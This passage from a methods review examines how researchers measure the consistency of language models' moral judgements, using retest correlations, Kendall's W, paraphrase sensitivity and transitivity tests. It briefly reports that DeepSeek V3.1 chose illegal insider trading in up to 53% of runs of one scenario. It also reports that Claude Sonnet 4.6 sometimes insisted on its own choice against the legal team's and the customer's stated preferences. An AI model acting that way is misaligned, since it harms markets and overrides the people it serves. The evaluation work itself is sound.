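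Repeated runs are more useful at higher temperatures, where a model's choices vary more. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) ran a scenario about illegal insider trading 300 times at each of 11 temperatures. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every temperature. In *GYROval*, moving from temperature 0 to each provider's recommended setting did not significantly change the scores of any of the 11 models tested. Those scores are averages over 112 scenarios, so large changes on a few could cancel out.

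### Coefficient of variation

Han and Chua measure consistency with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. For example, P-scores of 58, 60 and 62 have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 2, so their coefficient of variation is 3.3%.

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, depends on which answer the tester counts. Suppose a model keeps a promise in 90% of its answers on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. The coefficient is then 3.3%. If the tester counts broken promises instead, the mean is 10% and the standard deviation is still 3 points, so the coefficient is 30%, even though the model is equally consistent in both cases.

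This also affects the DIT results. Claude 4's personal-interest and post-conventional scores had similar standard deviations, but their coefficients of variation were 5.5% and 2.2%, because the average personal-interest score was only about a third as high.

### Retest correlation

A retest correlation measures whether the items a model rated highest the first time also get its highest ratings the second time. If a model rates four acts 1, 2, 3 and 4 for wrongness, then 2, 1, 4 and 3, the correlation is 0.6. If the second ratings are 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every rating has risen by a point.

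In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (2026), Oliver, Crawley and colleagues used a related statistic, the intraclass correlation. Six models rated the acts in 90 Moral Foundations Vignettes on a five-point scale of wrongness. The researchers repeated the test five times within five hours, with the vignettes in a different random order each time.

| Model | Reliability of one run | Reliability of the average of five runs | One run, loyalty only | One run, sanctity only |
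|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Claude | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Grok 3 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Differences between the vignettes that persisted across runs accounted for about 77% of the variation in GPT-4's ratings and about half of the variation in Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The second column adds no new information because it can be calculated from the reliability of a single run. If one run has reliability r, the average of five has reliability 5r ÷ (1 + 4r), which turns 0.77 into 0.94. For a tester who plans to run the test once, the lower figure applies.

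Gemini's ratings of loyalty vignettes on one run were almost uncorrelated with its ratings on the next. This may be partly because the acts were hard to tell apart. Models rated loyalty violations the least wrong on average, and if nearly all the ratings are 1 or 2, changes of just one point can reorder the vignettes and produce a low correlation.

Oliver and colleagues conclude that the moral profiles were mostly stable, but they used the same wording each time. They also told the models in the opening prompt that answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning, which may have encouraged consistency. They report a temperature of 0 but used public chat websites, which rarely let users choose the temperature. All six models are now at least a generation old.

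### Kendall's W

Kendall's W measures how far several rankings agree, from 0 to 1. Suppose a tester ranks three models under three wordings of a test.

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

If the rankings agreed perfectly, the sums would be as far apart as possible: 3, 6 and 9. With m rankings of n models and no ties,

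W = 12S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank sum and the average rank sum. Here S is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, so W is 96 ÷ 216 = 0.44. Random rankings have an average W of 1 ÷ m, which is 0.33 with three rankings, so 0.44 is only slightly better than chance. With two rankings the chance average is 0.5. A value of W therefore means little without the number of rankings behind it.

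W depends only on how the models rank, so it can stay high even when their scores change. If three models score 60, 50 and 40 under one wording and 45, 35 and 25 under another, W is 1 although every model has lost 15 points. When models have similar scores, small changes can reverse the ranking. If the three score 50, 51 and 52 under one wording and 52, 51 and 50 under the other, W is 0 although no score has changed by more than 2 points.

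In *GYROval*, a case that resembles the second example, Trhlik and colleagues ranked nine models on emotions and personality traits in five deployment contexts. W averaged 0.66 and fell to 0.36 for fear. The models' scores differed by a median of only 0.3 percentage points, so tiny changes could reorder them.

### Rankings across roles, themes, languages and temperatures

*GYROval* studies whether rankings hold. Each scenario offers two legitimate actions that express opposite values, such as obedience and personal choice. A model gets one score for how often it picks the emancipative option over the obedient one, and another for how often it picks the secular option over the sacred one.

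The researchers compared model rankings across four roles (adviser, agent, chooser on someone's behalf and judge of someone's behaviour), seven themes such as family and work, two languages and two temperatures. They tested all 20 models across the roles and themes, and 11 of them also in Russian and at a second temperature. For each comparison, they generated 20,000 sets of random rankings to see how high W could go by chance.

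| What changed | W, emancipative | W, secular | 95% of random values fall below | Share of achievable agreement (emancipative, secular) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.740 | 0.510 | 0.373 | 82%, 62% |
| Theme | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.219 | 86%, 95% |
| Language | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.764 | 90%, 79% |
| Temperature | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.764 | 97%, 99% |

Every W is above the random range. Each role and theme has its own scenarios, so rankings would differ somewhat even if changing the role or theme had no effect of its own. To adjust for this in the last column, the researchers estimated the highest achievable agreement by reshuffling scenarios between roles and between themes. They expressed the results as average correlations between rankings, so the percentages don't follow directly from W. Changing the role altered the rankings most.

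The scores varied much more than these results suggest. On average, models picked the emancipative or secular option 79.7% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour but 57.3% when acting as an agent. The average also ranged from 54.9% on scientific themes to 75.6% on family ones.

The role also affected some models' scores more than others'. On the emancipative scale, DeepSeek V3.2's score varied by 7 percentage points between roles, while GigaChat 2 Max's varied by 46. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both scales, but the rankings of models in the middle changed a lot. T-lite, for example, ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipative scale. The results are enough to identify models near the top or bottom, but not to conclude that a model in 8th place ranks above one in 11th.

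Part of the agreement could come from position bias. The researchers kept the options in a fixed order, and the emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a program could identify it. A model that favoured the second option would score high in every role, theme and language, and the resulting W would look like evidence of stable values. The researchers found no substantial order effects in a pilot, but they have no record of the pilot's size or which models it included.

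None of the four changes is a paraphrase. *GYROval* describes the results as robust to incidental changes in "prompt formulation", but lists as a limitation that every test used the same prompt template. On other kinds of test, rewording the prompt can change how models rank. *GYROval* cites work by Mizrahi and colleagues in which W was below 0.55 across prompt templates on 10 of 25 benchmark tasks.

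### Rewording the same dilemma

To test rewording, Oh and Demberg balanced Takemoto's data, then presented each of 50,000 driving dilemmas in 16 formats. The formats differed in their labels, the order of the labels, the punctuation separating the instructions from the story, and whether they asked which case was better "for you" or "for autonomous driving".

| Model | Answers that changed, "Case 1/2" formats | Answers that changed, "(A)/(B)" formats | Dilemmas with the same answer in all 16 formats |
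|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.8% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7% | 41.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.1% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.4% | 25.4% | 12.6% |

Even for the largest model, changing only the punctuation altered about 11% of the answers. Some of these changes may have been due to chance, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.6. Their table doesn't show how many answers changed when the original prompt was run twice, so the effect of the rewording itself is unknown.

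The last column looks worse than the others partly because it requires 16 answers to match. If each format had changed Llama 3.1 70B's answers independently, only about 2% of the dilemmas would have kept the same answer throughout. In fact, 12.6% did, so the changes were concentrated in certain dilemmas, presumably those where the model had no strong preference. Weak preferences would also make a model switch between two nearly equal options, so the changes don't necessarily support Oh and Demberg's conclusion that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas.

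Libert and colleagues tested nine newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model acted as an agent in three scenarios and had to take or not take one action:

- An agent monitoring a chemical plant must decide whether to stop a leak before the legal review it has been told to wait for.
- A support agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer.
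- A financial company's agent must decide whether to answer a privacy question directly or just link to the policy.

The researchers wrote each scenario at five levels of seriousness and in five paraphrases, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. They also wrote versions with a clear answer, in which everyone affected preferred the same option and those in charge allowed it. They then calculated four components:

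- **Stability** compares the paraphrases. It is 1 if all five produce the action equally often, and 0 if two always produce it and three never do.
- **Monotonicity** is the net change in how often the model acts as seriousness rises, divided by the total movement. If the rates are 20%, 40%, 30%, 60% and 80%, the net change is 60 points and the total movement is 80, so the component is 0.75 before a correction for chance.
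- **Decisiveness** is 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over the levels of seriousness, where p is the share of runs in which the model acts. It is 1 if the model always or never acts, and 0 if it acts half the time.
- **Pareto viability** is 2c − 1, where c is the share of correct choices in the versions with a clear answer.

The overall score is the geometric mean,

C = (S × M × D × P)^(1/4),

with a negative P counted as zero. A model with components of 0.9, 1, 0.1 and 0.9 has an ordinary average of 0.73 but a geometric mean of 0.53, so one weak component lowers the score sharply. A zero on any component makes the whole score zero.

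Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. For eight of the nine models, paraphrasing at least one scenario changed how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a single level of seriousness. These figures depend on the paraphrases being morally equivalent, which is hard to guarantee because a new phrase might make a leak sound more urgent.

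In the privacy scenario, six models had decisiveness scores below 0.20. Libert and colleagues take this to mean that the same prompt produced opposite decisions about half the time. But they pooled the paraphrases before calculating decisiveness, so a model that always acted on three paraphrases and never on the other two would score 0.04 even if it never changed its answer to the same prompt. Llama 3.3 had a stability of 0.59 and a decisiveness of 0.15 in this scenario. Together these imply that its answers to a given prompt were on average about as divided as a 78–22 split. Much of its indecision therefore occurred within single prompts, but less than the decisiveness score alone suggests.

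A model's score in one scenario was a poor predictor of its score in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the privacy question. The published scores for the nine models give a W of 0.19 across the three scenarios, below the chance average of 0.33. Libert and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of their method, not a ranking of models, and three scenarios would be too few to rank them.

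Stable choices can also be inflexible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently answered the privacy question directly, which gave it a decisiveness of 1. But it sometimes insisted on a direct answer even when the legal team had said its information contained errors and the customer preferred to read the policy online.

### When the language changes

The language of a moral test can greatly affect its scores. In the multilingual DIT study, GPT-4's P-score was 13 points lower in Hindi than in English. In *GYROval*, switching to Russian moved the scores by only about 3 percentage points on average. The same team's earlier study, which used short one-off questions in five languages, often found larger differences between languages than between models. The researchers suggest that *GYROval*'s more detailed scenarios reduced the effect of language, but the two studies also measured different values in different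 sets of models.

Some differences between a model's answers in different languages are defensible. If a question in Hindi doesn't say where a story takes place, a model might reasonably assume India, where the law and people's expectations of family may differ. That reason no longer applies if the story says that Heinz lives in Germany. A tester can separate the effects of language and setting by changing one at a time.

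Adapting to local norms should also bring a model's answers closer to those of local people. Farid, Lin and colleagues tested this in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) with 13 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. One of their datasets contains moral judgements collected separately from speakers of six languages. They compared the models' answers in each language with its speakers' judgements using F1, a measure of agreement where 1 is a perfect match.

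| Language | Agreement with its speakers (F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models matched English speakers in English much better than Hindi speakers in Hindi. Translation can't explain the gap, because this dataset was not translated. The models may be weaker in Hindi, or Hindi speakers may have disagreed more with one another, which would make the majority view harder to predict. Either way, the low agreement is evidence that the models had not adapted to local norms.

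Farid and colleagues also examined the explanations of their best model, Qwen3.5-27B. A second model labelled the explanations, and an expert checked 40 of them. Qwen reasoned most often from consequences in every language except Hindi, where it reasoned most often from duty. This fits some research on South Asian values, but it doesn't show that the model had adapted to the culture, especially since the models' verdicts in Hindi matched local judgements so poorly.

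When a model's answers differ between languages, agreement with local speakers doesn't settle whether the difference is justified. Someone who thinks a right to life carries the same weight everywhere would say the language shouldn't affect the answers, even if they matched local opinion. Researchers therefore need to state in advance whether the test results should be the same in every language or match the views of each language's speakers.

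### What to vary and report before ranking models

Before ranking models, a study should at least:

- use several paraphrases of each story, in balanced item orders, and have someone else check that they are morally equivalent
- change some irrelevant details, such as names
- repeat some identical prompts to measure chance variation, at the temperature the results are meant to describe
- use enough stories to show whether the ranking depends on a few of them
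- test every language the conclusions are meant to cover
- report each model's exact version, the test dates, the settings and the missing answers
- publish scores for each story and wording, and give W with the value expected by chance.

If a study covers more than one version of a model, it should test them all with the same prompts. Otherwise, a change in the test could look like a change in the model.

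The scores should also be compared one wording at a time. Suppose two models have these P-scores:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 48 | 55 | 66 | 51 | 56 |
| Model B | 57 | 44 | 53 | 62 | 49 | 53 |
| Difference | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Model A scores higher than Model B under every wording, even though each model's score varies by 18 points across wordings. The average gap is 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 4.2. If Model A had been tested only with wording 2 and Model B only with wording 4, Model B would have appeared to be 14 points ahead.

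The confidence interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of wording. The tester should also make the same comparison story by story, and should not rank one model above the other if the interval for either comparison includes zero.

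## Whether a model's choices form a consistent ranking

A tester who reports that a model puts care above fairness and fairness above loyalty assumes that it would also put care above loyalty. This property is called transitivity, and any ranking requires it.

Suppose a model judges whipping a pony worse than faking a foul in a soccer match, and faking the foul worse than celebrating with the opposing team. If it then judges the celebration worse than the whipping, its choices form a cycle. No set of numbers can express how wrong it considers the three acts, because each act would need a higher number than the next one in the cycle.

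A cycle also makes the verdict depend on which two acts the model compares first. The model can look for the worst of the three acts by comparing two of them, then comparing the worse one with the third. If it starts with the whipping and the foul, it picks the whipping and then decides that the celebration is worse. If it starts with the foul and the celebration, it ends up picking the whipping as the worst act.

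The Defining Issues Test (DIT) can't reveal a cycle, because the respondent writes a single list. If a model ranks items 12, 7, 3 and 9 in that order, item 12 stands above item 3 even if the model would have chosen item 3 when shown only those two. To find cycles, a tester has to ask about each pair separately. Three options make three pairs, and six of the eight possible patterns of choices fit a ranking, so a model choosing at random would appear consistent three times out of four. Seven options make 21 pairs and 2,097,152 possible patterns, of which only 5,040 (0.24%) fit a ranking.

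### Three tests of transitivity

A model's choices between two options are rarely unanimous, so a tester needs a rule for how much variation a ranking can tolerate. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues use three:

- The weak utility model requires a single order that the model follows at least half the time on every pair.
- The high certainty model requires a single order that it follows at least 90% of the time on every pair.
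- The random utility model allows many orders. Each time the model chooses, it draws one of them at random and follows it.

*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) had already proposed the weak utility and random utility tests for language models, under different names.

Let AB be the probability that the model judges A worse than B, and define BC and AC in the same way. For three options, choices fit the random utility model if

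0 ≤ AB + BC − AC ≤ 1.

The limits hold because the sum is either 0 or 1 in each of the six possible orders of A, B and C. For example, if A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C, and the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The average over any mixture of orders therefore lies between 0 and 1.

| AB | BC | AC | AB + BC − AC | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
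| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.20 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.03 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the top row, the model usually judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. A mixture of consistent orders can produce this cycle. Ranking from worst to least bad, the model could follow the order A, B, C 45% of the time, C, B, A 25%, and B, C, A and C, A, B 15% each. Together these orders give exactly 0.60, 0.60 and 0.45.

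In the middle row, the model chooses A over B, B over C and A over C more than half the time, so its choices pass the weak utility test. But no mixture of rankings can produce these choices. A mixture would have to rank A above B in 90% of draws and B above C in 90%, so both would hold in at least 80% of draws. A would then be above C in at least 80% of draws, but the model chooses A over C only 60% of the time.

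The random utility test is strict. The model in the bottom row follows the order A, B, C almost without exception, and it still fails by 0.03. A failure can therefore come from a serious contradiction or from a trivial departure by a model that nearly always follows one order.

Even if a tester asked for the whole list many times, a model's answers to the DIT could not fail the random utility test. Each complete list is an order, so a collection of lists is always a mixture of orders, which is all the test requires. The tester could still find a cycle of the kind in the top row by counting how often each item ranks above each other item.

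### Five models and seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026. They used seven principles based on Moral Foundations Theory: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, physical care and emotional care. Each principle had six one-sentence vignettes describing a violation, which they sorted into six blocks from most to least severe. The mildest block includes a teacher who hits a sleeping student's hand with a ruler (physical care) and a mayor who says that the neighbouring town is much better (loyalty).

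The researchers gave each model all 21 pairs in each block and asked for the number of the morally worse situation. They then swapped the two situations in each pair and asked again. Six blocks in two presentation orders gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 across all models. The researchers read the probabilities that each model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token instead of repeating the questions in the same order.

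| Model | Weak utility (of 12) | High certainty (of 12) | Random utility (of 12) | Blocks with the same result in both presentation orders (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

Thirty-six sets passed the weak utility test, far more than chance would produce, since a random pattern of 21 choices has a 0.24% chance of fitting a ranking. The models' choices therefore have a good deal of structure, but only GPT-5.2 often followed its order decisively. DeepSeek passed the weak utility test in nine sets and the high certainty test in none, so its choices favoured an order, but not decisively.

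These pass-or-fail results don't show how badly a set failed. One pair at 0.49 instead of 0.51 can break a ranking of seven principles. At least three of the eight sets that passed the high certainty test failed the random utility test, as in the bottom row of the worked examples. The paper also gives the numerical tolerance of its random utility test only as a symbol, so readers can't tell how small a departure counted as a failure.

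Some failures look like more than noise. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had one cycle, among the same three vignettes, and it persisted when the presentation order was swapped. The vignettes describe a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general saying he would never buy an American product.

In 26 of the 30 comparisons, swapping the two situations changed the ranking or the cycles that prevented one. The other four include the two repeated cycles just described, so only two complete rankings stayed the same, both from GPT-5.2. The 26 changes varied widely in size. In GPT-5.2's first block, only authority and sanctity, which were next to each other in the ranking, switched places. In Gemini's fifth block, 20 of the 21 pairs reversed, and physical care fell from first place to last.

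Llama 4 and Grok each have one block with a reversal just as complete. Position or label bias would produce this pattern if it decided nearly every pair. So would an error in recording which vignette had which number, which the paper doesn't discuss. If such an error were the cause, these models' preferences would be steadier than they appear. Wasson and colleagues have published the probabilities, so other researchers can check.

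The method limits how far the results apply to ordinary use of these models. First-token probabilities reflect a model's answer before any reasoning, and the researchers switched reasoning off in every model that had it. They leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more consistent. They also excluded Anthropic's Claude models, which don't provide token probabilities.

We also can't read the rankings simply as rankings of principles, because each principle had only one vignette per block and the vignettes in a block were not equally severe. In the ratings that the researchers took from an earlier human study, the physical-care violation was worse than the loyalty violation in every block. A model that ranks physical care first may therefore just be putting the worst act first. This doesn't affect the tests of transitivity, which measure only whether the seven acts have an order.

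### How averaging can create a ranking

Researchers often pool a model's answers across many dilemmas before ranking its values. The averages can look consistent even if the individual choices are not. Suppose a model makes the following choices in two sets of dilemmas.

| | AB | BC | AC | AB + BC − AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 (a cycle) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Set 2 (an order) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
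| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

In Set 1, the model judges C worse than A 70% of the time. This completes a cycle, and the set fails all three tests. The average passes the weak utility and random utility tests. A tester who saw only the average would report that the model ranks A above B above C, although half of the data contradict that ranking.

If several sets of choices each pass the random utility test, their average also passes, because an average of mixtures of rankings is another mixture of rankings. Sets that fail the test can also have an average that passes. With the weak utility test, averaging can turn a fail into a pass or a pass into a fail. Wasson and colleagues give an example using the rates at which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C. One set has rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, which follow the order A, B, C, and another has rates of 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which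 follow the order B, C, A. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, every model except Llama 4 passed both the weak utility and the random utility tests. Gemini passed the random utility test on its average despite failing it in all 12 sets. The four averaged rankings were much alike, with physical care first and loyalty last in each, as in most people's rankings in an earlier human study. Wasson and colleagues call this apparent agreement an aggregation artefact and write that the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. In their table, however, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth block, in both presentation orders.

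The averaged rankings may also contain more real information than the word "artefact" suggests. One reason is that averaging over both presentation orders balances out position bias. Wasson and colleagues averaged over presentation orders and severity blocks in one step, so their results don't show which average produced the ranking. Averaging the two presentations within each block and then testing the 30 results would separate the two effects.

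The other reason is severity. Averaging the human ratings of the vignettes over the six blocks gives the order physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. The averaged rankings of GPT-5.2 and Gemini are the same except that emotional care and liberty are swapped. On average, these two models' choices seem to follow how bad people think the particular acts are. This regularity isn't a ranking of moral principles, and it doesn't predict what the models will choose in a given block.

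### Shifting priorities in longer stories

Win rates are another kind of average. In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 3,302 dilemmas that become more serious over five steps. In one, someone short of money finds a wallet, a stranger makes a doubtful claim to it, and the stranger then pulls a knife. At each step the model chose between two actions, with its earlier choices still in the prompt. Three language models labelled each action with a moral foundation, and human annotators settled cases where all three disagreed. Newer models have since replaced those tested, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

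Wu and colleagues conclude that the models don't rely on stable moral principles. They base this partly on what they describe as a cycle among care, sanctity and fairness, but the published win rates for the three don't form a cycle.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | GLM-4-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care over sanctity | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Sanctity over fairness | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Care over fairness | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

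Every figure is above one half, so all three models follow the order care, sanctity, fairness and pass the weak utility test. They also pass the random utility test, with sums between 0.64 and 0.70. They fail a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B and B over C more than half the time, this condition requires it to choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. DeepSeek-V3 would have to choose care over fairness at least 59% of the time, but it did so 52% of the time. Since each pair of values came up in different stories, the 7-point gap may reflect the stories more than the model's values.

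The evidence for shifting priorities is stronger. Between the first and last steps, the share of choices in which Llama 3 70B put loyalty above sanctity rose from 22% to 59%, and the share in which it put authority above liberty fell from 62% to 33%. Yet the direction of a model's overall preference for or against each foundation mostly stayed the same, and models favored care throughout. The dilemmas at the fifth step also differ from those at the first, so a change of priority may be a reasonable response to the new circumstances.

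### Consistency compared with random choice

An earlier study, *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025; first appeared in 2024), used a looser standard. It tested 39 models of that period on five questions, such as whether withholding the truth to spare someone's feelings is acceptable. Each model answered all five questions at once by picking from a menu of 100 combinations of answers, with each answer on a scale from 0 to 5. It did this 161 times with different menus.

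The menus allow a test from economics, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. If a model picks combination X when Y is on the menu, and picks Y when Z is on the menu, it has revealed a preference for X over Z, and its other choices should not contradict this. A model that passes completely chooses as if each combination had a fixed value. No model passed completely, so Seror tested whether each was more consistent than random choices from the same menus. Two models were more consistent than 99% of the random data sets, and another five were more consistent than 95%.

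Seror takes this as a sign of approximately stable moral preferences in at least one model from each major provider. But about two of the 39 models would beat 95% of the random data sets by luck, and 32 models did not reach that level. One of the seven that did was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, so passing the test seems to require little moral sophistication. Seror's estimates of the seven models' best answers all lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. A model that always picked the combination nearest the middle would be perfectly consistent, but only because of its response style.

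### Judging two acts together

A ranking of single acts is more useful if it predicts how a model judges combinations of them. *Every Act Has Its Price* tests this in its Moral Trolley Arena, a collection of 229 acts with Elo ratings. The test uses 160 profiles of people, each described by two acts, and draws on only 20 of the 229 acts. If a model simply added the acts up, the sum of the two acts' ratings would predict the profile's rating.

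That sum explains 73% of the variation in the profiles' ratings on average. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the paper, reports that the ratings are also less spread out than addition predicts. A profile whose acts total 100 points more is rated only 86 points higher. Some of this compression comes from the rating method, since even simulated judges that always added up the acts produced a difference of 97 points. Correcting for this raises the real models' figure to 89.

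The models also give extra weight to extreme acts. All ten rated profiles that combine a heroic act with a slightly wrong one higher than profiles with two mildly good acts, by 35 points on average, although the two kinds of profile have almost the same average sum (2,119.0 and 2,120.1). In the Elo formula, a 35-point gap gives the higher-rated profile a 55% chance of winning, so the effect is consistent but small. Human judgements were less clear. In five comparisons of this kind, 25 people sided with the models 62% of the time, compared with 91% in five comparisons where one profile had a much higher sum.

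A preference for extreme acts doesn't violate transitivity, because a model can rank all 160 profiles consistently without adding anything up. These ratings also couldn't reveal a cycle, because Elo, like the Bradley-Terry model, assumes an order. If a model always chose A over B, B over C and C over A, the three ratings would stay close together, as if the model were indifferent between them. The Arena adds evidence that ratings from one set of choices predict another set fairly well, which would be unlikely if the models' choices were mostly incoherent.

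The ranking of foundations generalizes less well because it depends on which acts are included. With all 229 acts, authority had an average rank of 1.3 among the five foundations and care had 3.7. With only the 20 acts that the researchers used in the profiles, care came first in all ten models and authority fell to an average rank of 4.6. The models' choices were the same in both calculations. One of the four authority acts in the smaller set is "A person who enforced a rule."

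The two versions of the paper also give different accounts of what the models were asked. In the earlier draft, the question is which of two people a self-driving car should save. In the newer version, it is which person is morally better, but the number of choices and the ratings are the same. This difference affects what the ratings mean, because someone might save a morally worse person for other reasons.

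### Several orders in one model

One reply to all these tests is that a model does not need a single fixed order of values. People disagree about morality, and language models learn from text by people on every side. Wasson and colleagues cite an argument by Haas and colleagues that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. On this view, cycles could result from combining several orders that are each consistent.

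The best evidence for this reply is in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). The researchers gave seven open-weight models every pair of 50 characters from the Moral Machine experiment, a study of whom a runaway car should spare. The models chose which character to sacrifice, under four wordings of the question and with each pair presented in both orders. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The violations of strong stochastic transitivity were too large to come from a single ranking plus independent noise, even when the wording and presentation order were held fixed.

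Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five orders. On each choice, it picks order k with probability πₖ and follows it, with some noise. They summarise the result as an effective number of orders,

exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ),

which is 1 when one order does all the work and 3 when three orders share it equally. Human choices in the Moral Machine split into three orders with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which makes about 2.6. The largest group spared children and pregnant women, while the second largest spared doctors and executives at their expense.

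| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives of isotopes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On most tasks, the mixture predicted choices between unseen pairs at least as well as a single order did, with some of the largest gains on the Moral Machine. But the table's last two columns weaken the case that multiple orders reflect plural values. There is one right answer to which of two cities has more people, yet four of the seven models still needed at least two orders. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among 50 cities in two of its orders and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call the city results structured confusion and interpret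 the moral results as a plurality of values. We can't distinguish the two from the statistics alone, and they acknowledge that nothing independent confirms what the orders represent. Gemma 3 12B's moral orders, for instance, match neither of the two main human ones. Some of the numbers are also uncertain, because two of the fits in the table did not converge well (Qwen 2.5 on the Moral Machine and Qwen 3.6 on half-lives) and the method became less accurate with five orders in simulations.

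Wasson and colleagues found that a mixture of orders fitted only 13 of 60 sets, but their random utility test required the mixture to reproduce the choices exactly. A mixture can fail that test and still predict choices better than a single order does, so these results don't necessarily contradict theirs. The studies also used different models and materials.

### Which failures plural values excuse

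A model with plural or context-sensitive values may rank the principles differently in different blocks because the acts differ. For example, someone who thinks fairness matters more than authority can still judge graffiti on a courthouse worse than a bribe to get an apartment repainted. A model that draws on several rankings will also often be divided between answers, so failing the high certainty test is not necessarily a fault. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the model is used. Wasson and colleagues suggest that a single ranking, applied consistently, may be the right target for high-stakes settings governed by protocol.

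A mixture of orders can also explain a cycle if the choices pass the random utility test, as the choices of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.45 do. In the results of Wasson and colleagues, all 13 sets that passed the random utility test also passed the weak utility test, so a mixture explains none of the 24 sets without a single order. Some of the 24 may have failed narrowly, but the published results don't show whether they did.

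A defender of the models could go further and say that each comparison draws attention to different considerations. An interrupted speech may look like a question of manners when compared with an insult, but like a question of respect for institutions when compared with a general's contempt for his country's products. Chawla and colleagues list comparison on several dimensions among the known causes of cycles, and it would fit the cycle that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek shared. This defence might show that each of a model's choices is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the ranking. A tester could still report what the model chose in each pair, but would have no grounds for a table that places authority above or below loyalty.

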